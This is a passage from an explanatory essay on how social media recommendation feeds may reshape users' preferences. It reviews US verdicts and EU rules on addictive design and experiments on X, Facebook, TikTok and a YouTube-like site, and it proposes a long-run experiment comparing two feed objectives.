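In the United States, much of the pressure has come through the courts. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had designed their platforms negligently and failed to warn users. CBS News' *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges* reports that the jury awarded the plaintiff, Kaley, $6 million, with Meta responsible for 70%. Both companies said they would appeal. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reports that the judge refused to overturn the verdict in June. In August Meta agreed to pay nearly $16.7 billion to settle a suit by most US states over addictive features, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta bows to EU pressure, pledges two-click reporting of illegal content*, a DPA news agency report.

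Kaley's lawyers had to show that the companies' negligence was a substantial factor in harming her, but not that it was the only cause. The jurors could consider endless feeds, autoplay and notifications, but were instructed to ignore the content she saw, because American law shields platforms from liability for their users' posts. This instruction would make it much harder to bring a claim that a feed had changed someone's tastes, because the evidence would include what the feed showed them.

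New York and California passed laws in 2024 that restrict personalised feeds for minors unless a parent consents. These laws change only the default, so families can still choose a personalised feed.

### Does any rule address preference change?

None of these laws and cases treats a change in preferences as a wrong in itself. The DSA forbids interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or that otherwise impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. The EU's AI Act bans certain manipulative techniques that materially distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm. Because both rules are about decisions, a feed that slowly wore Theo down until he loved jazz might break neither. He now freely chooses to listen to it and hasn't been harmed.

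The November findings come closest to addressing changes in what users want. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes a loop in which the feed shows users more of a theme after they interact with it. But the Commission objects to the loop because it may damage users' mental health, so the complaint would not apply if the loop changed what they like without harming their health.

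The remedies don't fully address changes in what users want either. If a woman dislikes videos she can't stop watching, her explicit preferences are better evidence of what she wants than her watch time. But they don't help if the feed has already persuaded her to ask for those videos. A reset button deletes what the platform has learned about a teenager but doesn't change what he has come to like, so if he clicks on the same things as before, the old feed will return within weeks.

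Legislators have some reason to leave this gap. A general rule against changing preferences would need a baseline and a list of acceptable changes, and it could restrict teachers and novelists as easily as feeds. Legislators can identify lost sleep or an eating disorder with much less controversy. But the law then offers little guidance on feeds A and B when both leave people well.

### Voters whose feeds have shaped them

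Suppose a company lets its users vote between feeds A and B, and everyone prefers and votes for the feed they already use. If 600 of 1,000 voters use A, it wins by 600 to 400. The result depends on which feed had more users before the vote, so a company that expected a vote would have a reason to sign people up early.

Parents, schools and newspapers shape every voter's views, so this objection would discredit every election if it required voters whom nothing had influenced. The problem here is that the recommender system being voted on has shaped the voters' views in its own favour, and one of the interested parties controls it. A referendum on a newspaper monopoly would raise the same worry if people could read only that newspaper.

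The worry matters most when the result of a vote would have been different if the other feed had launched first, as it would for a choice between A and B. But users of both feeds might vote to stop notifications at night, and the objection to that vote would be much weaker. A company or legislature could put such questions to a vote with more confidence than a choice between feeds.

Independent information can correct false beliefs, such as how much sleep users of each feed lose. Users of A can also learn from it that people who move to B usually come to rate it at 8 within a year. They would then know that their present dislike of B is a poor predictor of how they would feel about it after switching, and could compare the feeds on other grounds. This works best if the panel gets its information outside the feeds. Whoever writes the briefing gains influence, so both sides should be able to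 challenge it. Information has less effect on someone who understands all this and still doesn't want to become a person who likes B.

Repeating the vote can mislead people. Suppose A wins at first with 52%, and each year a tenth of its remaining opponents get used to it and start to support it. After five years, the company can point to 72% support. B would have reached 72% in the same way if it had started with 52%, so growing approval is weak evidence that the choice was good. Review is still valuable because some harms take years to appear, but a review panel should include people who have left the platform and people who never joined. Parliaments sometimes pass laws that expire unless renewed, and a similar rule for objectives would at least make the company argue its case again.

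A mistake does less harm if it can be reversed, though users' old tastes take longer to restore than ranking weights, which a platform can change back in an afternoon. If users of feed A move to feed B and their rating climbs steadily from 3 to 8 over a year, they average 5.5 that year, 2.5 points below the 8 they would have averaged by staying. That loss is real but temporary, so the choice still counts as reversible. But people have to want to reverse it, so the feed that most needs an outside check may be one its users would never vote to change.

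A dissatisfied user can leave a platform without persuading a majority, if she knows of an alternative and can take her contacts with her. Making it easy to leave also has a collective benefit, because it keeps several feeds in use. People's tastes then form in different ways, and a panel drawn from the whole population is less likely to approve whatever one company has taught its users to like. But being able to leave does little for someone whose feed has shaped her preferences so that she doesn't want to.

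## What experiments show about feeds changing their users, and how an objective could be tested

The ratings of 8 and 3 in the two-feed example are invented. If real feeds hardly change what people want, users of feeds A and B would usually agree on which is better, and a company could rely on their preferences. If real feeds change people a lot, the company needs a judgement of its feed that the feed hasn't influenced. Researchers have evidence on both points, but they know more about opinions than tastes because most of the large experiments concern American politics.

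### Switching an algorithm on and off

The best evidence that an ordinary feed changes people comes from an experiment on X. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned American users to X's algorithmic or chronological feed and paid them to use it for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. The study was completed by 4,965 people. About three quarters had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand and the rest the chronological one, so the researchers could study both switching the algorithm on and switching it off.

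Switching from X's chronological feed to its algorithmic one made people's opinions more conservative, by 0.12 standard deviations (SD) on an index of questions about policy and current events. For example, 25% of those who switched thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Their party loyalties and their hostility to the other party didn't change detectably. They also used X more, but reported no change in well-being.

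Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on the same index (0.02 SD). Gauthier and colleagues think this is partly because users who were new to the algorithm started following conservative activists, and a follow lasts until the user cancels it. In a smaller sample, they found that if these users went back to a chronological feed, posts from conservative accounts would be 60% more common there than in the feeds of people who had never left. So a chronological baseline preserves some of the algorithm's influence.

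The difference between switching on and switching off may have another cause. Only about 1,200 participants started on the chronological feed, and they had chosen it. Adjusting for age, education and similar traits didn't remove the difference. But participants who chose the chronological feed may care more about controlling what they see, and the researchers couldn't adjust for that.

It is unclear how much of the change was in users' preferences. Ranking immigration above other issues is close to a preference, but thinking that an investigation is an attempt to stop a campaign is a belief, and users who chose to follow an activist may have kept following out of inertia. The result also does not show that X's algorithm used opinion change to raise engagement, as simulated recommenders have learned to do. The algorithm favoured posts with several times as many likes, and the political shift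 may have been a side effect.

### Taking things away on Facebook

During the 2020 US election, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues worked with Meta to switch existing Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds. They reported the results in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (2023). Users spent less time on the platforms and saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources. Over three months, their opinions on issues, feelings about the parties and political knowledge did not change significantly. This looked reassuring in 2023, but in light of the X experiment, it could also mean that the algorithm's influence persists after someone switches it off.

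Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, tested whether people become more extreme when they hear mostly from their own side. For three months, they reduced content from politically like-minded friends, pages and groups from about 54% of some users' feeds to 36%. Among 23,377 participants, they found no measurable effect on eight political attitudes and beliefs, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out effects of 0.12 SD or more. The experiment on X found an effect of about 0.12 SD, on different questions, so the two results hardly conflict, even in size.

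Nyhan and colleagues also report something closer to a measure of taste. During the three months when people saw fewer posts from their own side, they engaged with a larger share of them. We would expect that share to fall if people's liking for these posts depended on seeing many of them, so the taste may have survived the scarcity intact. But the share could also have risen because Facebook kept only the most appealing of these posts near the top.

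The researchers reduced like-minded content rather than increasing it, to limit the ethical risks. That was reasonable, but it means they tested only whether showing people less of this content reverses its effects, and not whether showing them more has any effect.

### Slanted recommendations on a copy of YouTube

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, added slant to the recommendations on a website they built to look like YouTube. They ran four experiments with 8,883 people. In three of these, participants watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose up to four more from a list of recommendations. For some participants, three of every four recommendations took the same side as the video they had just seen, compared with two of every four for the others. Sessions averaged 23 minutes.

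The slanted recommendations changed what people watched. Among conservatives, the share of liberal videos fell by 12 percentage points, and among liberals it rose by 6. But someone picking at random would also have shifted by about 12 points, because more of the recommended videos were from one side. Viewing data can therefore show a large shift even if nobody's tastes have changed.

Attitudes to gun control and the minimum wage barely changed, except for shifts of 0.03 and 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 in one of the studies. In the fourth experiment, some people watched a sequence of increasingly extreme videos, and the effects on attitudes were again minimal. Liu and colleagues warn that these results don't rule out effects from years of viewing or on a small number of susceptible people. For ethical reasons, they also avoided subjects such as white nationalism and vaccines, which worry many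 critics of YouTube.

### Changing the tone of a feed

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) used a browser extension to make the X feeds of 1,256 Democrats and Republicans more or less hostile. A language model identified posts that expressed, for example, hatred of the other party or support for political violence. After three days of normal use, the extension re-ranked each feed for a week, either moving these posts down or inserting more of them.

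On a scale from 0 to 100, people who saw fewer of these posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than people whose feeds hadn't changed, and those who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees cooler. (Northeastern University reports about 2 points in each direction for the version published in *Science* in 2025.) The estimates are uncertain, and the true warming could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to 4 degrees.

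Piccardi and colleagues also found that seeing fewer hostile posts made people less angry and less sad while they were scrolling. The day after the experiment ended, these people did not differ significantly from the control group in how they remembered feeling on social media that week, but they still felt warmer towards the other party. This suggests that the change in attitude was more than a passing mood, though nobody checked whether it lasted beyond that day. Milli and colleagues, who found that Twitter's engagement ranking made readers feel worse about their opponents, measured only immediate reactions.

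A much longer experiment comes closer to comparing objectives. It ran on Facebook, X and Reddit at once for six months around the 2024 US election. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) assigned 9,386 people to one of five new rankings or to the platforms' own. One new ranking moved compassionate or well-reasoned posts up and insults down, and another added news from credible sources across the political spectrum.

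Taken together, the five rankings reduced hostility between the parties by about 0.03 SD. The gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and the other one narrowed by 1.5 degrees. People spent about 20 seconds more a day on X and about 20 seconds less on Facebook, and reported slightly fewer positive experiences overall. So for X, the new rankings would do better on time spent but slightly worse on users' reports.

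Six months of these rankings changed people's feelings about as much as one week of Piccardi and colleagues' rankings did. A gain of 2.1 degrees every week would have added up to more than 50 degrees in six months. The comparison is loose, because the rankings differed and the longer experiment couldn't change what people saw on their phones, but it suggests that such effects level off. Stray, Baker and colleagues think they measured the effect after it had settled, since users take about three months to adjust to a change in a platform.

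### Ratings that follow the prediction

Evidence on tastes comes mostly from laboratories. In experiments published in 2013, Gediminas Adomavicius and colleagues showed people a recommender's predictions of how much they would like a television programme or a joke, some of which the researchers had altered. People's own ratings moved towards the number they had seen, and larger alterations moved them further. The effect depended on how reliable people thought the system was. The same group later found that arbitrary recommendations also changed how much people would pay for a song, even after they had listened to a sample.

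These experiments measured stated preferences and willingness to pay at the time, so they don't show whether lasting tastes changed. Someone who can't decide between three stars and four may go with the predicted rating on the screen. Paying more for a song is harder to dismiss, but the buyer may trust the prediction and expect to notice something in the song on a second listen. To show that her taste had changed, researchers would have to ask her again weeks later, without showing her a prediction.

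Even if tastes don't change, the effect makes ratings weaker evidence for an objective. Suppose a listener would have given a track three stars, but the app shows her a prediction of four and she gives it 3.3. The app's error has fallen from 1 to 0.7 even though its model of her hasn't improved. A platform can avoid this particular problem by asking for ratings before it shows any ratings.

### Why weeks don't settle years

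None of the field experiments measured an effect more than about a day after the treatment ended.

| Experiment | Length of treatment | What it measured | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gauthier and colleagues | 7 weeks | Attitudes, beliefs, accounts followed | At the end, on the assigned feed |
| Guess and colleagues | 3 months | Attitudes, knowledge, time spent | During treatment |
| Nyhan and colleagues | 3 months | Attitudes, beliefs, engagement | During treatment |
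| Liu and colleagues | 23 minutes on average | Attitudes, viewing choices | Immediately afterwards |
| Piccardi and colleagues | 7 days | Attitudes, moods | During treatment and the next day |
| Stray, Baker and colleagues | Up to 6 months | Attitudes, experiences, time spent | During treatment |

A three-month experiment can't show whether a small effect will grow into a large one over years. Suppose a feed shifts some attitude by 0.02 SD in its first three months, which is too little for most of these experiments to detect. If it adds the same amount every three months, the shift after ten years is 0.8 SD, which is very large. If each addition is instead four fifths of the one before, the total never exceeds 0.1 SD.

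Most of the experiments also changed the feeds of individual participants and left everyone else's the same. A user with a calmer feed still talks to friends who have the old one, and still sees posts by people who learned to write for the old one. Stray, Baker and colleagues expect that the effects would be larger if a platform changed the ranking for everyone. The average effect can also be small even when a few people changed a lot.

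But the weak results count against claims of large, fast effects. If YouTube's recommendations could radicalise ordinary viewers in an evening, Liu and colleagues should have seen some sign of it, since their surveys were sensitive enough to detect the effect of the first video on moderates. Nyhan and colleagues should also have seen a change if removing a third of the like-minded posts from people's feeds could transform their politics within one campaign. Someone can still believe in large effects over many years, but they need a reason to think that small shifts keep accumulating, or that the damage happens early and doesn't reverse.

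Small effects would also make the two-feed problem less serious. Suppose newcomers would rate feed A at 6.5 and feed B at 6, and a year on either feed adds 0.2 to a user's rating of it. Users of A then rate A at 6.7 and B at 6, and users of B rate A at 6.5 and B at 6.2. Both groups prefer A, so the company can follow their preferences. If newcomers would rate A at only 6.1, users of B prefer B after a year, by 6.2 to 6.1, and the company's choice again determines which feed its users prefer. But both groups then rate the two feeds so similarly that, by either group's ratings, a wrong choice does users little harm.

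### Asking people after a break

People may be able to judge a feed's influence better after time away from it, even if that influence is strong. In 2018 the economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid a random group of American Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. Those users gained about an hour a day, reported slightly higher well-being (by about 0.09 SD), and knew less about the news. About 80% said the break had been good for them, and weeks later the group was still using Facebook roughly a fifth less than the control group. They also asked for less money to stay away again.

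Engagement data could not have revealed this. The platform's log shows a user's activity stopping when she leaves and resuming when she returns, which looks like a satisfied customer coming back. It can't show how she would have felt if she had stayed away.

A month without Facebook can also change people's tastes. If people get used to whatever they have, those who leave should come to value Facebook less, and they did. Someone who has just spent a month away is therefore not a neutral judge. But she remembers life with and without Facebook, and most participants went back to Facebook but used it less. This is better evidence than the opinion of someone who has known only one of the two. The study included only people who would leave for about $100 or less, so the results may not apply to the users who value Facebook most.

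Researchers can also ask people to make decisions about their future use. In 2022, Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song published an experiment with about 2,000 smartphone users. Some got an app that let them limit their own screen time, with no reward for doing so, and their use of social media and similar apps fell by about 16%. Another group was paid to cut down for three weeks, and continued to use the apps less than the control group after the payments stopped. The payments therefore had a lasting effect on habits, but this doesn't show that people had come to like the apps less.

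The limits are evidence of a meta-preference, because people chose in advance to stop themselves from doing something they expected to want. A log would record only how long they used the apps, not that they wished to use them less. The feed may have influenced that wish as well. But if a feed shapes its users in its own favour, we would expect them to be content with how much they use it. Their wish to cut down is therefore harder to explain as the feed's doing than their satisfaction would be. The same goes for other criticism by a feed's own users. (It isn't impossible, since a feed can be full of posts about giving up one's phone.)

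### When people would rather nobody used it

A person may want to keep a social media account only because everyone else has one. In 2023 Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues reported experiments with American college students. On average, TikTok users wanted about $59 to give up the app for four weeks while other students kept it. But they would have paid about $28 for everyone at their college, including themselves, to give it up. For Instagram, the figures were $47 and $10.

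If we take the TikTok averages at face value, then

staying on with everyone else = leaving alone + $59

nobody using it = staying on with everyone else + $28

so nobody using it is worth $87 more to a student than being the only one to leave. Her $59 therefore doesn't show that TikTok makes her life better. It may mostly reflect how unpleasant it is to be left out. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a trap, because each student has a reason to stay on a product that many of them would prefer not to exist.

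Engagement data can't detect a trap like this, since a trapped student may use the app for hours a day. Asking whether she wants to keep her own account would also miss it. The researchers found it only by asking about a choice for everybody, which no individual can make on the app. The result concerns a four-week break, and a student who would like a month with everyone off TikTok might not want it to disappear for good.

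This can happen without anyone's tastes changing, so it is a problem for even the simplest form of preference satisfaction. It also doesn't show which objective a company should use, but the same pair of questions would work for objectives. A user might refuse a calmer feed for herself, because she would miss what her friends are arguing about, and still vote for everyone to have one.

### Letting each group judge the other's feed

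An experiment on the two-feed problem would have to last much longer than most of these and address different questions. The closest existing experiment, by Stray, Baker and colleagues, compared several rankings for six months, but its participants' feeds had already influenced them, and no group judged another group's feed.

A better test could work as follows:

1. Recruit people who are new to the platform. The X result suggests that giving existing users a different feed may not remove the old one's influence.
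2. Before they start, have them rate a fixed set of posts, videos or songs, and ask which of their tastes they would like to keep or change. Show them samples of both feeds and ask which they would choose.
3. Assign them at random to objective A, objective B or no account, for at least a year.
4. Repeat the ratings every few months, without showing any predictions. Also measure things that don't depend on taste, such as sleep and whether people can stop using the feed when they decide to.
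5. At the end, have everyone use both feeds for several weeks in random order, without knowing which is which, and compare them.
6. Put everyone on the same feed, or none, for a few months and ask again.

Personalisation makes the fifth step difficult. A version of feed B that learns from a woman's year on feed A will start by serving the tastes that A gave her. One solution is to pair people across the two groups who gave similar ratings at the start, then show her the feed of her partner in group B. She would then judge roughly what she would have been watching in group B.

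After the year, each group has a preference between the feeds. Write a for how much higher users of A rate feed A than feed B, and b for how much higher users of B rate feed A than feed B. Then

shared preference for A = (a + b)/2

effect of the feed on preference = (a − b)/2

Because the company assigned people at random, the two groups would have had about the same preference if the feeds had changed nothing. A difference between a and b is therefore an effect of the feeds. The groups agree on which feed is better whenever their shared preference for either feed is larger than that effect.

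| Possible result | a | b | Shared preference for A | Effect of the feed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both groups prefer A | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Each group prefers its own feed | 5 | −5 | 0 | 5 |
| Each group prefers the other's feed | −2 | 2 | 0 | −2 |

Averaging a and b assumes that a point means the same to both groups. Checking whether each group prefers A doesn't require that assumption, because each person only compares two feeds on her own scale.

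To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 SD between a and b, the company would need about 1,600 people in each group at the end. In the experiment by Stray, Baker and colleagues, 17,095 people installed the extension and 3,739 answered the final survey. At that rate, each group would need to start with about 7,000 people. The company should also pay people to answer the survey after they quit, because otherwise a feed that drove away the people who disliked it could score well.

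The participants would have to agree to an experiment that might change what they like, and those who agree may be less worried than most people about such changes. A company also couldn't ethically test a feed that it expected to do serious harm.

### Which results would favour which view

If both groups prefer feed A, defenders of preference satisfaction can justify choosing it over the other feed. The feeds may have changed people, but not enough to affect the ranking. A social choice theorist could then combine users' preferences without worrying much about when to ask them, and critics would find it hard to dismiss a vote between the feeds as the product of either feed.

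If each group prefers its own feed, the sixth step matters. If the difference between the groups disappears after a few months on a common feed, the feeds produced habits or passing familiarity, and the company can use the judgements people make after that period. If the difference lasts, it could still be a difference in skill, as Stigler and Becker would argue, and teaching each group about the other feed's material might remove it.

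If the groups still disagree, preferences at the end of the year can't rank the feeds, so the other measurements matter more. People who favour restraint would look at the group without accounts. If that group's tastes resemble those of feed B's users, feed A has moved people further from the baseline. People who judge the process would show participants how their tastes had changed, ask whether they object, and compare the answers with what the same participants had said beforehand. If users of A sleep less or find it harder to stop, well-being and capability theorists have a reason to prefer B that doesn't depend on anyone's taste in videos.

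Each group might also prefer the other's feed, perhaps because people tire of what they see every day. Whichever feed a company chose would then lead its users to prefer the other one. A company that followed its users' preferences would have to keep switching between the two, and might do better to offer a mixture.

The opinions people gave at the start would show whether their earlier and later selves disagree, but not which self should decide. If newcomers choose B but using A for a year makes them prefer A, a larger sample wouldn't settle whether A led them away from what they wanted or they learned what it has to offer.

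No result could establish that a company has the right to shape its users' tastes, or that being satisfied is all there is to living well. The experiment might also find that users of A and B are equally healthy, able to leave and glad of how they have changed, while each group firmly prefers its own feed. The company would then know that its choice of objective determines what its users will like, but running the experiment longer would not show which tastes to give them.
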